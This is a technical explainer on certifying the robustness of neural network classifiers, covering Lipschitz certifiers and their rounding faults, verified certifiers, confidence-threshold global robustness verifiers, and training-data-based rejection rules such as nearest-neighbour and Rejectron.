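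An attacker who knows the weights can search for an input that gives every class a score of zero. Tobler and colleagues found such inputs for networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion MNIST. The layers of these networks add no constants (biases) to their outputs, so an all-zero input also gives every class a score of zero, without any search.

The third fault is rounding. Computers usually store a network's numbers in a 32-bit floating-point format, which cannot represent nonzero numbers very close to zero. Tobler and colleagues built a network with two weights of about 10⁻³⁸, one positive and one negative, so that the sign of the input decides the class. The square of such a weight is about 10⁻⁷⁶, which the format rounds to zero. The code therefore computed a Lipschitz bound of zero and certified every input at every radius, including the input 0, which is on the decision boundary.

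### Why the power method gives too small a number

Fixing these errors would not make the power method safe, because it approaches the norm from below. At each step, it estimates the norm as the factor by which the matrix stretches one particular vector. The norm is the largest such factor, so the estimate can never exceed it. If the estimate is too low, the certified radius is too large.

Suppose a matrix stretches one direction by 3 and another by 2, so its norm is 3. The table compares the power method, started halfway between the two directions, with Gram iteration, which Tobler and colleagues chose instead.

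| Steps | Power method | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.550 | 3.606 |
| 1 | 2.859 | 3.138 |
| 2 | 2.969 | 3.014 |
| 3 | 2.994 | 3.0003 |

If the power method started exactly in the second direction, it would return 2 no matter how long it ran. A random start makes this very unlikely, so slow convergence is a more realistic problem. *How Many Power Iteration Steps do 1-Lipschitz Networks Need?* (2025) analyses matrices whose largest stretch factors are nearly equal. For a network with 27 layers and 65,536 inputs per layer, such matrices can require more than 10,000 steps per layer to bring the error in the network's bound below 1%, and about 1,000 steps to bring it below 10%. The bound is the product of the layers' norms, so if each of the 27 norms were 1% too low, the bound would be 24% too low and every certified radius would be 31% too large.

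These matrices are a deliberately hard case, but the analysis suggests that training may produce similar ones, because it favors weights for which the estimate is low. The same analysis also bounds the error after a given number of steps from a random start, so a developer could add that margin to the estimate and get a bound that holds with high probability.

Building the limit into the network doesn't always avoid the problem. Brau and colleagues describe a common design that divides a layer's weights by a power-method estimate of their norm, to give the layer a Lipschitz constant of 1. If the estimate is too low, the constant is above 1. Training with a penalty for non-orthogonal weights has a similar weakness, because the weights become only approximately orthogonal.

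### How the replacement works

The new certifier does most of its computation once, after training. It first uses Gram iteration to find an upper bound on the norm of every layer except the last. This method repeatedly replaces the weight matrix M with MᵀM, its transpose times itself, which squares the norm each time. After n rounds, the program computes the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries), which is never smaller than the norm of the resulting matrix. It then takes n further square roots to undo the squaring. Each round increases the largest stretch factor relative to the others, so the bound tightens quickly, as the table shows.

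The entries would soon become very large, so the program rescales the matrix in each round and cuts its entries to 16 decimal places. Cutting could lower the norm, so the program measures what it cut off and adds a bound on that loss to the result. To avoid underestimating square roots as well, the program starts with a guess at least as large as the root of x and repeatedly averages the guess with x divided by the guess. For x = 2, this gives 2, 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.41422, all above the true root.

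Next, the program bounds how fast the gap between each pair of scores can change. It multiplies the norm bounds of the earlier layers by the length of the difference between the two classes' rows in the last weight matrix. If the earlier norm bounds multiply to 3 and the two rows differ by the vector (2, 1), whose length is about 2.24, the bound is about 6.71.

Only the last step happens for each input. The program checks that the network's top score exceeds every other class's score by more than ε times the bound for that pair of classes. In the example, a radius of 0.1 requires a gap of more than 0.671. A tie has a gap of zero and always fails, which rules out the second fault. All these calculations use exact fractions instead of floating-point numbers, which rules out the third.

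Tobler and colleagues wrote the program in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The programmer states what each routine requires and guarantees, and Dafny tries to prove that the guarantee holds for every permitted input. The norm routine must return a value no lower than the true spectral norm. The final check must return "certified" only if every input that could have produced the given scores is locally robust at radius ε, assuming the Lipschitz bounds are valid. The proof takes a few textbook facts as axioms, including that the Frobenius norm is at least as large as the spectral norm and that the spectral norm of MᵀM is the square of M's.

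### What the verified certifier achieved

Tobler and colleagues tested the certifier on three networks that they had trained with the GloRo method.

| Benchmark and ℓ2 radius | Hidden layers (neurons) | Accuracy | Certified robust | Verified robust accuracy | Time to compute bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 8 (1,024) | 98.4% | 95.74% | 95.40% | 17 minutes |
| Fashion MNIST, 0.25 | 12 (1,664) | 89.1% | 83.65% | 79.54% | 20 minutes |
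| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 8 (1,536) | 57.7% | 46.12% | 35.95% | 19 hours |

Checking one output then took about 8 milliseconds on a laptop, including reading and printing text, whatever the size of the network.

The old code reported verified robust accuracy only slightly higher than the verified certifier did, by 0.01 points on MNIST, 0.03 points on Fashion MNIST and 0.22 points on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, attacks showed that at most 97.46% of the images could be robust, so the certifier missed no more than 1.72% of them. The faults and the power method therefore made little difference, at least for these three networks, which nobody had tampered with. This suggests that the published GloRo results are roughly right, although Tobler and colleagues did not recheck the 2021 networks.

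The certifier's main limitation is that it handles only dense networks (every neuron in a layer connects to every neuron in the next) with ReLU activations and no biases. Such networks do badly on photographs. On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt's verified robust accuracy was more than twice as high as theirs at almost the same radius.

### Rounding in the network itself

The Dafny proof describes a network that computes with real numbers, whereas a deployed network rounds after every operation. The theorem covers the deployed network only if rounding never changes the predicted class. Tobler and colleagues left this gap for future work, and Murray took it up in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. The bounds in a Lipschitz certifier are usually too high, and Murray asked whether this slack was enough to compensate for rounding errors.

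The verified certifier's guarantee did not always hold in 32-bit arithmetic. For each of the three networks, a search found 30 pairs of close inputs that the network put in different classes, although the certifier had declared one input in each pair robust at a radius that covered the other. These radii ranged from about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the larger radii in the table above, a search around the certified test images found no such failure. Rounding errors in ordinary networks are far smaller than the gaps between their scores, but the certifier never checks this.

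An attacker who controls the weights can make the rounding errors large. Murray added one million to every neuron in the MNIST network's last hidden layer and gave the output layer a bias that cancels it. In exact arithmetic, the change has almost no effect. In the 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so the output layer's sums pick up rounding errors that remain after the cancellation. The network kept 98.33% accuracy, and the certifier still accepted 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. For 24 of them, the search found another image within the radius that the network classified differently. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates on Fashion MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10. The search was incomplete and may have missed more.

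No Lipschitz constant can cover these errors. Rounding can shift a score by a fixed amount between two inputs that are almost identical, so the rate of change has no limit. Murray therefore keeps the constant for the ideal network and bounds the rounding separately. An input passes if, for every rival class,

gap − L · ε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0.

Here L is the bound for that pair of scores, E₁ bounds the rounding error in the gap at the input itself, and E₂ bounds it at every input within ε. The program computes E₁ and E₂ layer by layer. Each layer multiplies the error it receives by roughly the layer's norm and adds a new error proportional to the size of the numbers it handles. The check also confirms that no number grows too large for the format. It rejected every false certificate that the searches found.

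| Benchmark | Verified robust accuracy, ignoring rounding | Covering 32-bit rounding | Covering rounding, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

The last column replaces part of the worst-case bound with measurements from a more precise 64-bit run of the same network. A developer can take these measurements before deployment. CIFAR-10 loses the most because its inputs are large compared with the radius. On average, the allowance for rounding was slightly larger than the allowance for the attacker's change. In 16-bit arithmetic, the check certified nothing on any network.

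Murray also ran Gram iteration in 64-bit arithmetic with a proven allowance for its rounding, which cut the time for the CIFAR-10 bounds from 19 hours to 19.5 seconds. But this certifier is about 2,000 lines of Python that have not been proven correct. Rocq, a proof checker, has confirmed the theory behind it, and its exact-arithmetic part reproduces the Dafny program's results. For now, users who want to account for the network's rounding must rely on unverified code, because the verified code ignores that rounding.

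Even a correct allowance for rounding depends on knowing how the network will run. The result of a floating-point sum depends on its precision and on the order of the additions. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 1 in 64-bit arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit arithmetic. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) hid a neuron that computes this sum in an MNIST network and used it to switch the network's behaviour. The network's accuracy was 98.11% in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. Another of their networks, sensitive to the order of addition, scored 0.11% when a graphics card processed images one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them in batches of ten.

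All eight verifiers they tested missed at least one of these hidden switches. None was a Lipschitz certifier. Murray's bound holds for any order of addition within a layer's sums, but only for the number format the developer specifies. It does not cover hardware that merges several operations into one.

Besides rounding, file conversion can cause mismatches. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) point out in *TorchLean* that developers usually convert a network to another file format before verifying it, and the converted version may treat image borders or the order of dimensions differently. A proof about that version can be valid and still not apply to the network in use. Their system defines the network once, in the proof language Lean, and uses that definition both to run the network and to check its certificates. The proofs don't cover the fast routines that run on graphics cards, so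 users still have to trust those.

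## Verifying trained networks with a confidence threshold

GloRo training changes the network, and an ordinary network would reject almost every input under the same check. Another approach leaves a trained network unchanged and sets a confidence threshold. The system rejects every answer below the threshold, and a verifier tries to prove that no small change to an input can turn one confident answer into a different confident answer. The proof covers all inputs in a stated region and has to succeed only once, before deployment. The deployed system then only runs the network and compares its confidence with the threshold.

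### Limits on how far the scores can move

An older version of global robustness concerns the scores. A network's score f is (ε, δ)-globally robust on a region if, for all inputs x and y in it,

‖x − y‖∞ ≤ ε implies |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ δ.

This limit suits a controller, such as one that sets a car's speed, because similar situations should lead to similar actions. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024) point out in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* that it is much less informative about a classifier. If each score may change by at most δ = 0.5, scores of 3.0 and 2.9 can become 2.8 and 3.1, which changes the class while respecting the limit. A change from 9 and 1 to 6 and 2 breaks the limit, but the class stays the same.

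If the top score leads by more than 2δ, the property guarantees that the predicted class cannot change. The reasoning is the same as for the GloRo reject score, where δ is the Lipschitz bound times ε. But a single δ has to hold even where the network is steepest in the region, so a rule based on 2δ can reject many stable inputs.

### Comparing only confident answers

*Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) includes confidence in the definition of robustness, an idea taken from Chen and colleagues' work on security classifiers. Most networks convert their scores into positive numbers that add up to 1 using softmax, which divides e to the power of each class's score by the sum of these powers over all classes. For example, scores of 2 and 0 become 0.88 and 0.12. The network's confidence is the largest of these numbers.

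A network satisfies confidence-based global robustness at threshold τ and radius ε if, for all x and y in the region,

‖x − y‖ ≤ ε and conf(x) > τ implies class(x) = class(y).

Inputs near the decision boundary no longer rule the property out, provided that the network is unsure about them. But one confident answer is enough to trigger the requirement, even if the network is unsure about the other input. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (June 2026) proposes a weaker, symmetric version:

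‖x − y‖ ≤ ε, conf(x) > τ and conf(y) > τ implies class(x) = class(y).

In the paper's example, a network labels a photograph "dog" with 95% confidence. Someone alters a few pixels, and the label becomes "cat" with 60% confidence. If the system rejects everything below 80%, nobody acts on the wrong label. The symmetric version therefore allows this change, although the original, asymmetric version does not.

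A classifier with one input x and two scores, x and 0, can satisfy the symmetric property but not the asymmetric one. It picks the first class when x is positive, and its confidence exceeds 0.75 when x is more than ln 3 (about 1.10) from zero. With τ = 0.75 and ε = 1.5, the asymmetric property fails because the classifier puts 1.1 in the first class with confidence just above 0.75 and puts −0.4, which is 1.5 away, in the second class with confidence 0.60. The symmetric property holds because confident inputs of different classes are more than 2 ln 3 (about 2.20) apart.

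With the same threshold, the asymmetric property holds up to a radius of about 1.10 and the symmetric one up to about 2.20. The two properties correspond to the two guarantees of GloRo Nets, with low confidence in place of ⊥. Only the asymmetric property covers attacks that start from a rejected input. Any network that satisfies the asymmetric property also satisfies the symmetric one at the same or a higher threshold.

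### Why two runs are harder to check than one

Local robustness fixes x, so the verifier needs to examine only the network's runs on inputs near x. In the global properties both inputs vary, so a counterexample is always a pair of runs. Such properties are called 2-safety properties.

Athavale and colleagues place two copies of the network side by side and treat them as a single network, which reduces the task to ordinary verification. The solver Marabou then searches for two inputs within ε of each other that the copies classify differently, with the first copy confident. The second copy doubles the number of ReLU units. Each unit either passes its input on or outputs zero, and the solver may have to try both cases. With 15 such undecided units per copy, there are up to 32,768 combinations for one copy and about 1.1 billion for two. Solvers skip most combinations, but the worst case still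 grows exponentially with the number of undecided units.

Larger input regions are also harder to verify. Close to one fixed input, most units are always on or always off, but over a larger region more of them are undecided. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that, in one test on a digit network, an average of 17 of the 2,068 units in the two copies were undecided when an eighth of the pixels could vary, and 406 when all of them could.

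Marabou accepts only piecewise-linear functions, so Athavale and colleagues replace softmax with an approximation. Its error is negligible for two classes, about 0.17 for three and 0.33 for five. To prove robustness at a threshold of 0.9 for a five-class network, the solver must therefore prove that the approximate network is robust at about 0.57. With ten classes the error reaches 0.5, and the method can't prove robustness at any threshold.

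Their networks had up to 50 neurons. For one that rates credit applicants, the solver found counterexamples at thresholds below 0.7. The lowest threshold it could prove was 0.75, which took 45 seconds to find. They also let one feature change freely, for instance a defendant's ethnicity in a network that predicts reoffending. They proved that such a change cannot alter the answer when the confidence is above 0.999. It can alter the answer when the confidence is below 0.969, and the approximation error left the range in between undecided.

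### Following the difference between two runs

TwoSafe, the verifier in the June 2026 paper, runs sets of inputs through both copies of the network at once and tracks how much the two runs can differ. The paper's example network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. One hidden unit computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂), the other computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and the output is their sum. To make this a classifier, we add a second class whose score is always 1, and we use a radius of 0.1 for each input.

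**Describing the inputs.** A zonotope describes a set of points as a centre plus fixed steps, each multiplied by a coefficient between −1 and 1. The range from 0 to 1, for example, is 0.5 + 0.5a. TwoSafe writes x₁ in the two runs as

0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05p and 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05q.

The shared coefficient a keeps the inputs of the two runs close together, while p shifts one input and q shifts the other. A third zonotope represents their difference, 0.05p − 0.05q, which is at most 0.1 in size. A machine-checked proof shows that these expressions cover exactly the pairs of inputs between 0 and 1 that are at most 0.1 apart. If both runs had identical expressions, the analysis would miss every pair of different inputs. If the expressions were unrelated, the analysis would lose the information that the inputs are close.

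Zonotopes pass through the first layer's weighted sums without error. The first unit receives x₁ + x₂, which lies between 0 and 2, and the second receives x₁ − x₂, which lies between −1 and 1. Each unit's input differs by at most 0.2 between the two runs.

The first ReLU unit never receives a negative number, so it changes nothing. The second can receive either negative or positive numbers. On its range, ReLU(v) lies between v/2 and v/2 + 0.5, so the zonotope for each run replaces it with this band and adds a coefficient for the position within the band. The two new coefficients are unrelated, so subtracting one run from the other gives a loose bound, under which the outputs could differ by as much as 0.7.

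The third zonotope avoids this. When two numbers pass through a ReLU, the difference between the results always lies between zero and the original difference. The second unit's outputs therefore differ by at most 0.2, and the bound on the difference in the final output is 0.3, compared with a true maximum of 0.2.

**Checking the property.** A class can have a confidence above τ only if its score exceeds every other score by more than ln(τ/(1 − τ)), which is just over 0.2 when τ is 0.55. Breaking the symmetric property would require an output above 1.2 in one run and below 0.8 in the other, a difference of more than 0.4. The bound of 0.3 rules this out, but the bound of 0.7 does not. With more classes, TwoSafe solves a small optimisation problem for every pair of classes, using all three zonotopes.

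**Splitting.** If this check finds a possible violation, TwoSafe runs the network on the pair to see whether the violation is real. If it is not, TwoSafe splits the problem in two by halving the range of a coefficient. Halving the range of *a* gives one part in which x₁ goes from 0 to 0.55 and another in which it goes from 0.45 to 1, so every close pair lies in at least one part. If TwoSafe cut the range of x₁ at 0.5, neither half would contain the pair 0.48 and 0.53.

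### What TwoSafe proved

The tests covered four kinds of network. The smallest predicts whether law students will pass the bar exam. Another classifies particles at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, on chips that must produce results in real time. ACAS Xu, a standard benchmark for verifiers, contains networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. The last network recognises activities such as walking or standing from 561 sensor values. The law school network was tested only at a threshold of 0.6, and the others at several thresholds between 0.6 and 0.99. The table shows the lowest threshold at which TwoSafe completed a proof within two hours.

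| Network | Inputs | ReLU units | Radius | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law school | 4 | 7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Particles (CERN) | 16 | 80 (2 layers) | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 (6 layers) | 0.001 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Activities | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Activities | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.9 |

The 2024 method, which according to the paper can handle 15 ReLU units, verified only the law school network. On the others, it timed out, ran out of memory or reported false counterexamples.

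The radii are small. A radius of 0.01 is 1/200 of each activity sensor's range of 2. At that radius, TwoSafe found a real counterexample to the symmetric property at a threshold of 0.6 and returned no verdict at 0.7 or 0.8. On the particle network, it returned no verdict at 0.6 or 0.7 for either property. A missing verdict may mean that the property is false or only that the analysis was too coarse.

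Depth seems to increase verification time more than width or the number of inputs does. The activity network has 500 units, and each successful proof took less than 13 seconds and needed no splitting. Its developers had also trained it with a penalty on large weights, which tends to make verification easier. On ACAS Xu, the symmetric proof at 0.6 took 6,914 of the permitted 7,200 seconds and 168,798 splits. At 0.99 it took 146 seconds and 2,838 splits, since a higher threshold leaves fewer pairs to check.

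### Splitting on the difference itself

SABRE, the August 2026 verifier from Fukuda and colleagues, checks the older (ε, δ) property. It uses branch and bound, which means computing a rough bound, splitting the problem where the bound is too loose, and repeating on each part. SABRE splits on whether a unit's input is larger in the first run or in the second, whereas verifiers for local robustness usually split on whether one ReLU unit is on or off.

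One such split removes all the error in the example network. The bound of 0.3 was too high to settle the asymmetric property at τ = 0.55, where a violation needs a difference of just over 0.2. If the second unit's input is at least as large in the first run as in the second, its output rises by at most the change in x₁ minus the change in x₂. The first unit adds the change in x₁ plus the change in x₂, so the total is at most twice the change in x₁, or 0.2. The opposite case gives the same limit, so the property holds.

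Fukuda and colleagues ran SABRE on 817 problems, with time limits from seven minutes to two hours. SABRE starts with an existing verifier, RaVeN, which does not split, and continues only if RaVeN fails. They also tried two versions that split on single runs, and the last column gives the better of the two.

| Benchmark | Neurons | Problems | Solved by RaVeN | Added by SABRE | Added by splitting single runs |
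|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 305 | 230 | 42 | 67 | 12 |
| Digits, dense | 1,034 | 156 | 31 | 54 | 27 |
| Digits, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 23 | 27 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,862 | 158 | 10 | 23 | 31 |
| Traffic signs | 6,287 | 117 | 9 | 33 | 24 |

RaVeN and SABRE together solved 319 problems, or 39%. SABRE's splitting method helped most when the two inputs could be further apart. On CIFAR-10, it solved 5 additional problems at a radius of 1/256, while splitting single runs solved 16. At a radius of 3/256, SABRE's method solved 8 additional problems and splitting single runs solved 4.

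These networks are much larger than TwoSafe's, but the image problems are global only within a small box around one chosen image. Both inputs must lie in this box, where each pixel can differ from the image by at most 2/256 to 12/256, depending on the problem. Like results on a test set, such a proof gives no guarantee for inputs far from the chosen image.

### Thresholds that real images cannot reach

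TwoSafe's comparison with earlier work leaves out VHAGaR, the verifier that Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen published in 2024. VHAGaR handled image networks with 20 to 2,077 neurons and covered all possible images by allowing every pixel to take any value from 0 to 1. It measures confidence as the gap between the top score and the runner-up, which avoids softmax. For a given kind of change to an image, it searches for the smallest gap above which the change can never alter the class. Like the asymmetric property, this guarantee places no condition on the confidence of the altered image.

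VHAGaR also encodes two copies of the network, with a yes-or-no variable for every ReLU unit in each copy. An optimiser searches for the most confident image that a permitted change can push into another class. It tightens upper and lower bounds on that image's confidence, so a user who stops it early still gets a valid range. To speed up the search when the change only blackens a few pixels, VHAGaR uses one variable for both copies of any unit that doesn't depend on those pixels, because the unit behaves identically in both. It also runs an attack from up to 10,000 images to find vulnerable confident images quickly, which gives the optimiser a good lower bound.

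With three hours per problem, VHAGaR's lower and upper limits were 1.9 percentage points apart on average, measured as a share of the highest lead that the network can give any image. A version of Marabou adapted to the same task left a gap of 154.7 points, and VHAGaR was about 131 times faster.

The table gives averages for two digit networks, on the same scale.

| Neurons | Permitted change | Smallest safe lead | Highest lead among real digits |
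|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | every pixel by up to 0.05 | 57–58% | 73% |
| 100 | every pixel by up to 0.1 | 80–81% | 73% |
| 2,077 | every pixel by up to 0.05 | 25% | 42% |
| 2,077 | black 5 × 5 square in a corner | 2% | 42% |
| 2,077 | rotation by 10° | 79% | 42% |
| 2,077 | shift by 1 to 3 pixels in each direction | 99% | 42% |

When the safe lead is higher than the lead of every digit in the dataset, the guarantee is true but useless because the system would reject them all. This happens for rotations and shifts, and for the smaller network when every pixel can change by 0.1. The pairs of images that force the threshold so high may look nothing like digits, but VHAGaR cannot exclude them. The network withstands changes to the corner square much more easily because it makes little use of those pixels.

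### What the guarantee depends on

The proof covers only a bounded box of inputs. For images, the box can contain every possible input, and for the activity network it covers the full normalised range of the sensors. A deployed system can check whether an input lies in the box and reject it if not. But for ACAS Xu, the box was a small part of the input space. The first input variable, for example, could vary only between 0.6 and 0.68 on a scale from −1 to 1.

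A proof can also hold only because no input reaches the threshold. The example network's output is always between 0 and 2, and the other class has a score of 1, so no input has a confidence above 0.73. The network therefore satisfies both properties at a threshold of 0.8 for any radius, but a system with that threshold would reject every input. TwoSafe looks for inputs that reach the threshold and found some for every network except those of ACAS Xu, whose guarantees may therefore cover no inputs. The credit network's guarantee may also cover none, because the proof above 0.75 held even at the largest radii that Athavale and colleagues tried.

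Confidence also depends on the scale of the scores, which does not affect the predicted class. Multiplying the one-input classifier's scores by 10 reduces the distance from zero at which it reaches 0.75 confidence from 1.10 to about 0.11, and the symmetric property then fails at a radius of 1.5. Dividing the scores by 10 instead increases that distance to about 11. A developer could make almost any network pass by shrinking its scores until no input is confident. A threshold therefore means little without the share of real inputs that exceed it, which TwoSafe's evaluation does not report.

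Athavale and colleagues treat calibration, or adjusting confidence to match accuracy, as a separate problem. If developers rescale the confidence scores after the proof, the old threshold no longer applies, and they must convert it to the new scale or run the verifier again.

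## Rejecting inputs unlike the training data

GloRo Nets and confidence thresholds protect only against small changes to an input, and they can accept an input that resembles nothing in the training data. Two papers handle such inputs by comparing them with the training data. Neither limits how far an attacker can move an input, but one assumes that the attacker can move it only in randomly chosen directions, and the other assumes that the learner sees a batch of the attacker's inputs before it classifies or rejects any of them.

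### Unlimited changes in random directions

A neural network's last hidden layer turns each input into a list of numbers, and a simple rule picks the class from that list. The list is called the input's representation, and it can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A tiny change to a photograph can move this point a long way, because an ordinary network's Lipschitz constant is very large.

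*An Analysis of Robustness of Non-Lipschitz Networks* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2023) considers an extreme case of this, in which an attacker can move the representation any distance, but only within a random subspace, such as a line or a plane through the original point. The attacker knows the network, the input, its true class and the subspace, and picks the best point for the attack. The change to the photograph is small, so its true class stays the same. An input has n₁ features, its representation has n₂ dimensions, and the attacker's subspace has n₃.

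An attacker who can move an example any distance along a single random line (n₃ = 1) can defeat any classifier that must always answer. For at least one class, and for almost every example of it, the attack succeeds with a probability of nearly one half or more. The proof uses a ball around the origin, so large that almost all examples lie close to its centre relative to its radius. The classifier divides the ball among its classes, so at least one class fills no more than half of it. Moving the ball's centre to an example of that class hardly changes its contents, so the classifier assigns a random point in the moved ball to another class with a probability of nearly one half or more. Picking a random point amounts to picking a random direction and then a distance. Since the attacker can choose the distance, a random direction gives at least the same chance of success.

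The argument depends on the direction being random. Suppose representations have three numbers, class A sits at (1, 1, 1), class B sits at (−1, −1, −1), and the classifier takes a majority vote of the signs. An attacker who can set any one number to any value can't change the predicted class of either point, because the other two numbers still form a majority. Moving along a random line changes all three numbers. Far enough from the starting point, the signs depend only on the direction of movement, and moving the opposite way reverses them, so one of the two directions always leads to a majority for the wrong class.

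### The nearest-neighbour rule

The defence finds the training example whose representation is closest to that of the new input. If the distance is less than τ, the classifier returns that example's class, and otherwise it returns ⊥. The classifier therefore rejects almost the whole representation space and accepts only small balls around the training examples. To cause an error, an attacker must get an input's representation into a ball around an example of the wrong class.

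Let r be the distance from the input's representation to the nearest training example of a different class, and suppose τ is a tenth of r. In two dimensions, about 6.4% of random lines through the input pass within τ of that training example. In three dimensions, only 0.5% do, and each further dimension reduces the share by roughly another factor of ten. In general, the probability that the attacker can cause an error is at most

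m · (cτ / (r·√(1 − n₃/n₂)))^(n₂ − n₃) + m · c₀^(n₂ − n₃).

Here m is the number of training examples, each of which is a possible target. The exponent n₂ − n₃ is the number of dimensions in which the attacker cannot move. The attacker can cancel the part of the distance r that lies inside the subspace, and the square root is the fraction of r that typically remains. The second term covers the rare cases in which much less remains. The proof shows that the constants c and c₀ exist, with c₀ below 1, but does not give their values.

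With 10,000 training examples and a bracketed ratio of 0.1, ten spare dimensions make the first term 10,000 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one in a million. With three spare dimensions the term is 10, which guarantees nothing because no probability exceeds 1. These figures give the whole bound only for an attacker with one direction, where the bound is m(τ/r)^(n₂ − 1). With more directions, the second term can be larger than the first. If c₀ were 0.9, the second term would need 219 spare dimensions to fall below one in a million.

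The rule is useful only if ordinary inputs are within τ of a training example, which happens when the data form tight clusters. Suppose 100 balls of radius τ/2 cover all the data and each contains at least 1% of it. Two points in the same ball are at most τ apart, so if every ball contains a training example, every ordinary input is within τ of one. By the formula of Balcan and colleagues, 922 random training examples are enough for every ball to contain at least one with 99% probability.

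### Experiments with random subspaces

Balcan and colleagues tested the rule on CIFAR-10 with representations of 512 numbers. They trained the networks by contrastive learning, which pulls the representations of related images together and pushes the others apart. Related images are those of the same class in the supervised version, and altered copies of the same image in the self-supervised version. The rule has a second setting, σ, and deletes any training example within σ of one from another class. The table shows results for an attacker with one random line and τ = 2.0.

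| Training | σ | Attacks that caused an error | Ordinary images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0 | 33.4% | 0.0% |
| Supervised | 1.8 | 22.0% | 0.1% |
| Supervised | 2.0 | 4.8% | 3.3% |
| Self-supervised | 0 | 26.2% | 28.7% |
| Self-supervised | 1.8 | 17.7% | 29.9% |
| Self-supervised | 2.0 | 3.1% | 49.9% |

A standard linear classifier on the same representations never rejects an input, and it failed on every image. The rule's best result was a failure rate of 4.8%, which includes the 4.1% of images it got wrong without any attack.

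Deleting training examples matters so much because the bound falls sharply in 512 dimensions. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the bound is already below one in a million when r is 5% larger than τ. Nearly all the successful attacks must therefore have been on images within about τ of a training image from another class, and deletion removes many of those training images.

The defence weakened with larger subspaces. For supervised training and τ = 1.0, the share of images that the rule still classified correctly or rejected fell from 94.5% with one direction to 86.3% with 100 and 74.7% with 200. The true figures may be lower, because these tests used a faster, approximate attack. With one direction and no distance limit, so that the rule never rejected, this attack left 93.5% of answers correct, whereas the exact attack left almost none.

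### Can an attacker aim?

In all these experiments, the program drew the subspace at random and moved the representation directly, without altering any photographs. The experiments therefore confirm the geometry but do not test whether changes to pixels move representations in random directions.

There is good reason to doubt that real attacks move the representation in random directions. Standard attacks compute which change to the input raises a wrong class's score fastest, and so push the representation towards that class. In the example with 11 dimensions, fewer than one random line in ten billion passes close enough to a particular training example of the wrong class, but an attacker who can choose the direction does not depend on chance. Balcan and colleagues allow some directions to be more likely than others, but their bound grows roughly in proportion to how strongly the distribution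 favours any subspace, so a factor of ten billion would make the guarantee useless.

Balcan and colleagues call their model an abstraction, and acknowledge that in a real network the distance would have some limit and the available directions would not exactly form a subspace. Their example function fits the model only because they construct it by assigning a large random direction to each ordinary input. A direct test would be to alter an image's pixels so that its representation moves toward that of a training image from the wrong class. Until someone shows that such attacks fail, the bound is a reason to reject unfamiliar representations, but not a guarantee for a deployed network.

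### Learning from test inputs without their labels

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) makes no assumption about distance or direction, so the test inputs can be anything. They might be explicit images that a spammer has partly covered with a coloured rectangle, or lung scans that show a disease unknown at the time of training. An attacker who finds one misclassified input can send it repeatedly, so a classifier that must always answer can be wrong on nearly every test input. A rejection rule chosen in advance has the same weakness if it accepts even one misclassified input. The learner therefore looks at the test inputs, without their true classes, before deciding which to reject.

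The simplest case is an interval on a line, where inputs between two unknown numbers are positive and all others are negative. Suppose the training data include positives at 3 and 5, with the nearest negatives at 2 and 6. Everything from 3 to 5 must be positive, and everything below 2 or above 6 must be negative. The learner rejects whatever falls between 2 and 3 or between 5 and 6, and classifies the rest without error.

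If all the training examples are negative, the positive interval could lie in any gap between two neighbouring examples. Suppose there are 10,000 training examples and 10,000 test inputs. The learner rejects the inputs in every gap that contains more than 100 test inputs and labels the rest negative. The interval fits inside a single gap, so the learner makes at most 100 errors, or 1%, wherever the attacker puts the test inputs.

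This rule also rejects few ordinary inputs. At most 99 gaps can each hold more than 100 of the 10,000 test inputs. Even if the attacker fills the 99 widest gaps, those gaps contain only about 5.6% of ordinary inputs on average, for any continuous distribution. A learner that couldn't see the test inputs would have to reject every gap or risk an attacker sending every input into a gap it accepts.

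### The Rejectron algorithm

Goldwasser and colleagues extend this idea to any class C of possible classifiers, provided that one of them is the true rule. Let P be the distribution of the training data and Q the distribution of the test inputs. Their learner must satisfy, with probability at least 1 − δ,

(share of P rejected) + (share of Q accepted and misclassified) ≤ ε.

They call this PQ learning. It limits rejections only on P because, if Q has nothing in common with P, the learner may have to reject every test input. If one distribution can be turned into the other by changing at most a tenth of the draws, the rejection rate on Q is at most 10 percentage points higher than on P.

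Their algorithm, Rejectron, starts with n labelled training examples and n unlabelled test inputs:

1. Fit a classifier h to the training examples.
2. Among the classifiers in C that agree with h on every training example, find the one, c, that disagrees with h on the most test inputs not yet rejected.
3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the test inputs, reject every input on which c and h differ and return to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

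Each round rejects more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. Ordinary training software can do step 2 by fitting a classifier to an artificial dataset. This dataset contains each training example n + 1 times, labeled with h's answer, and each remaining test input once, labeled with the opposite of h's answer. The classifier that fits it best is c.

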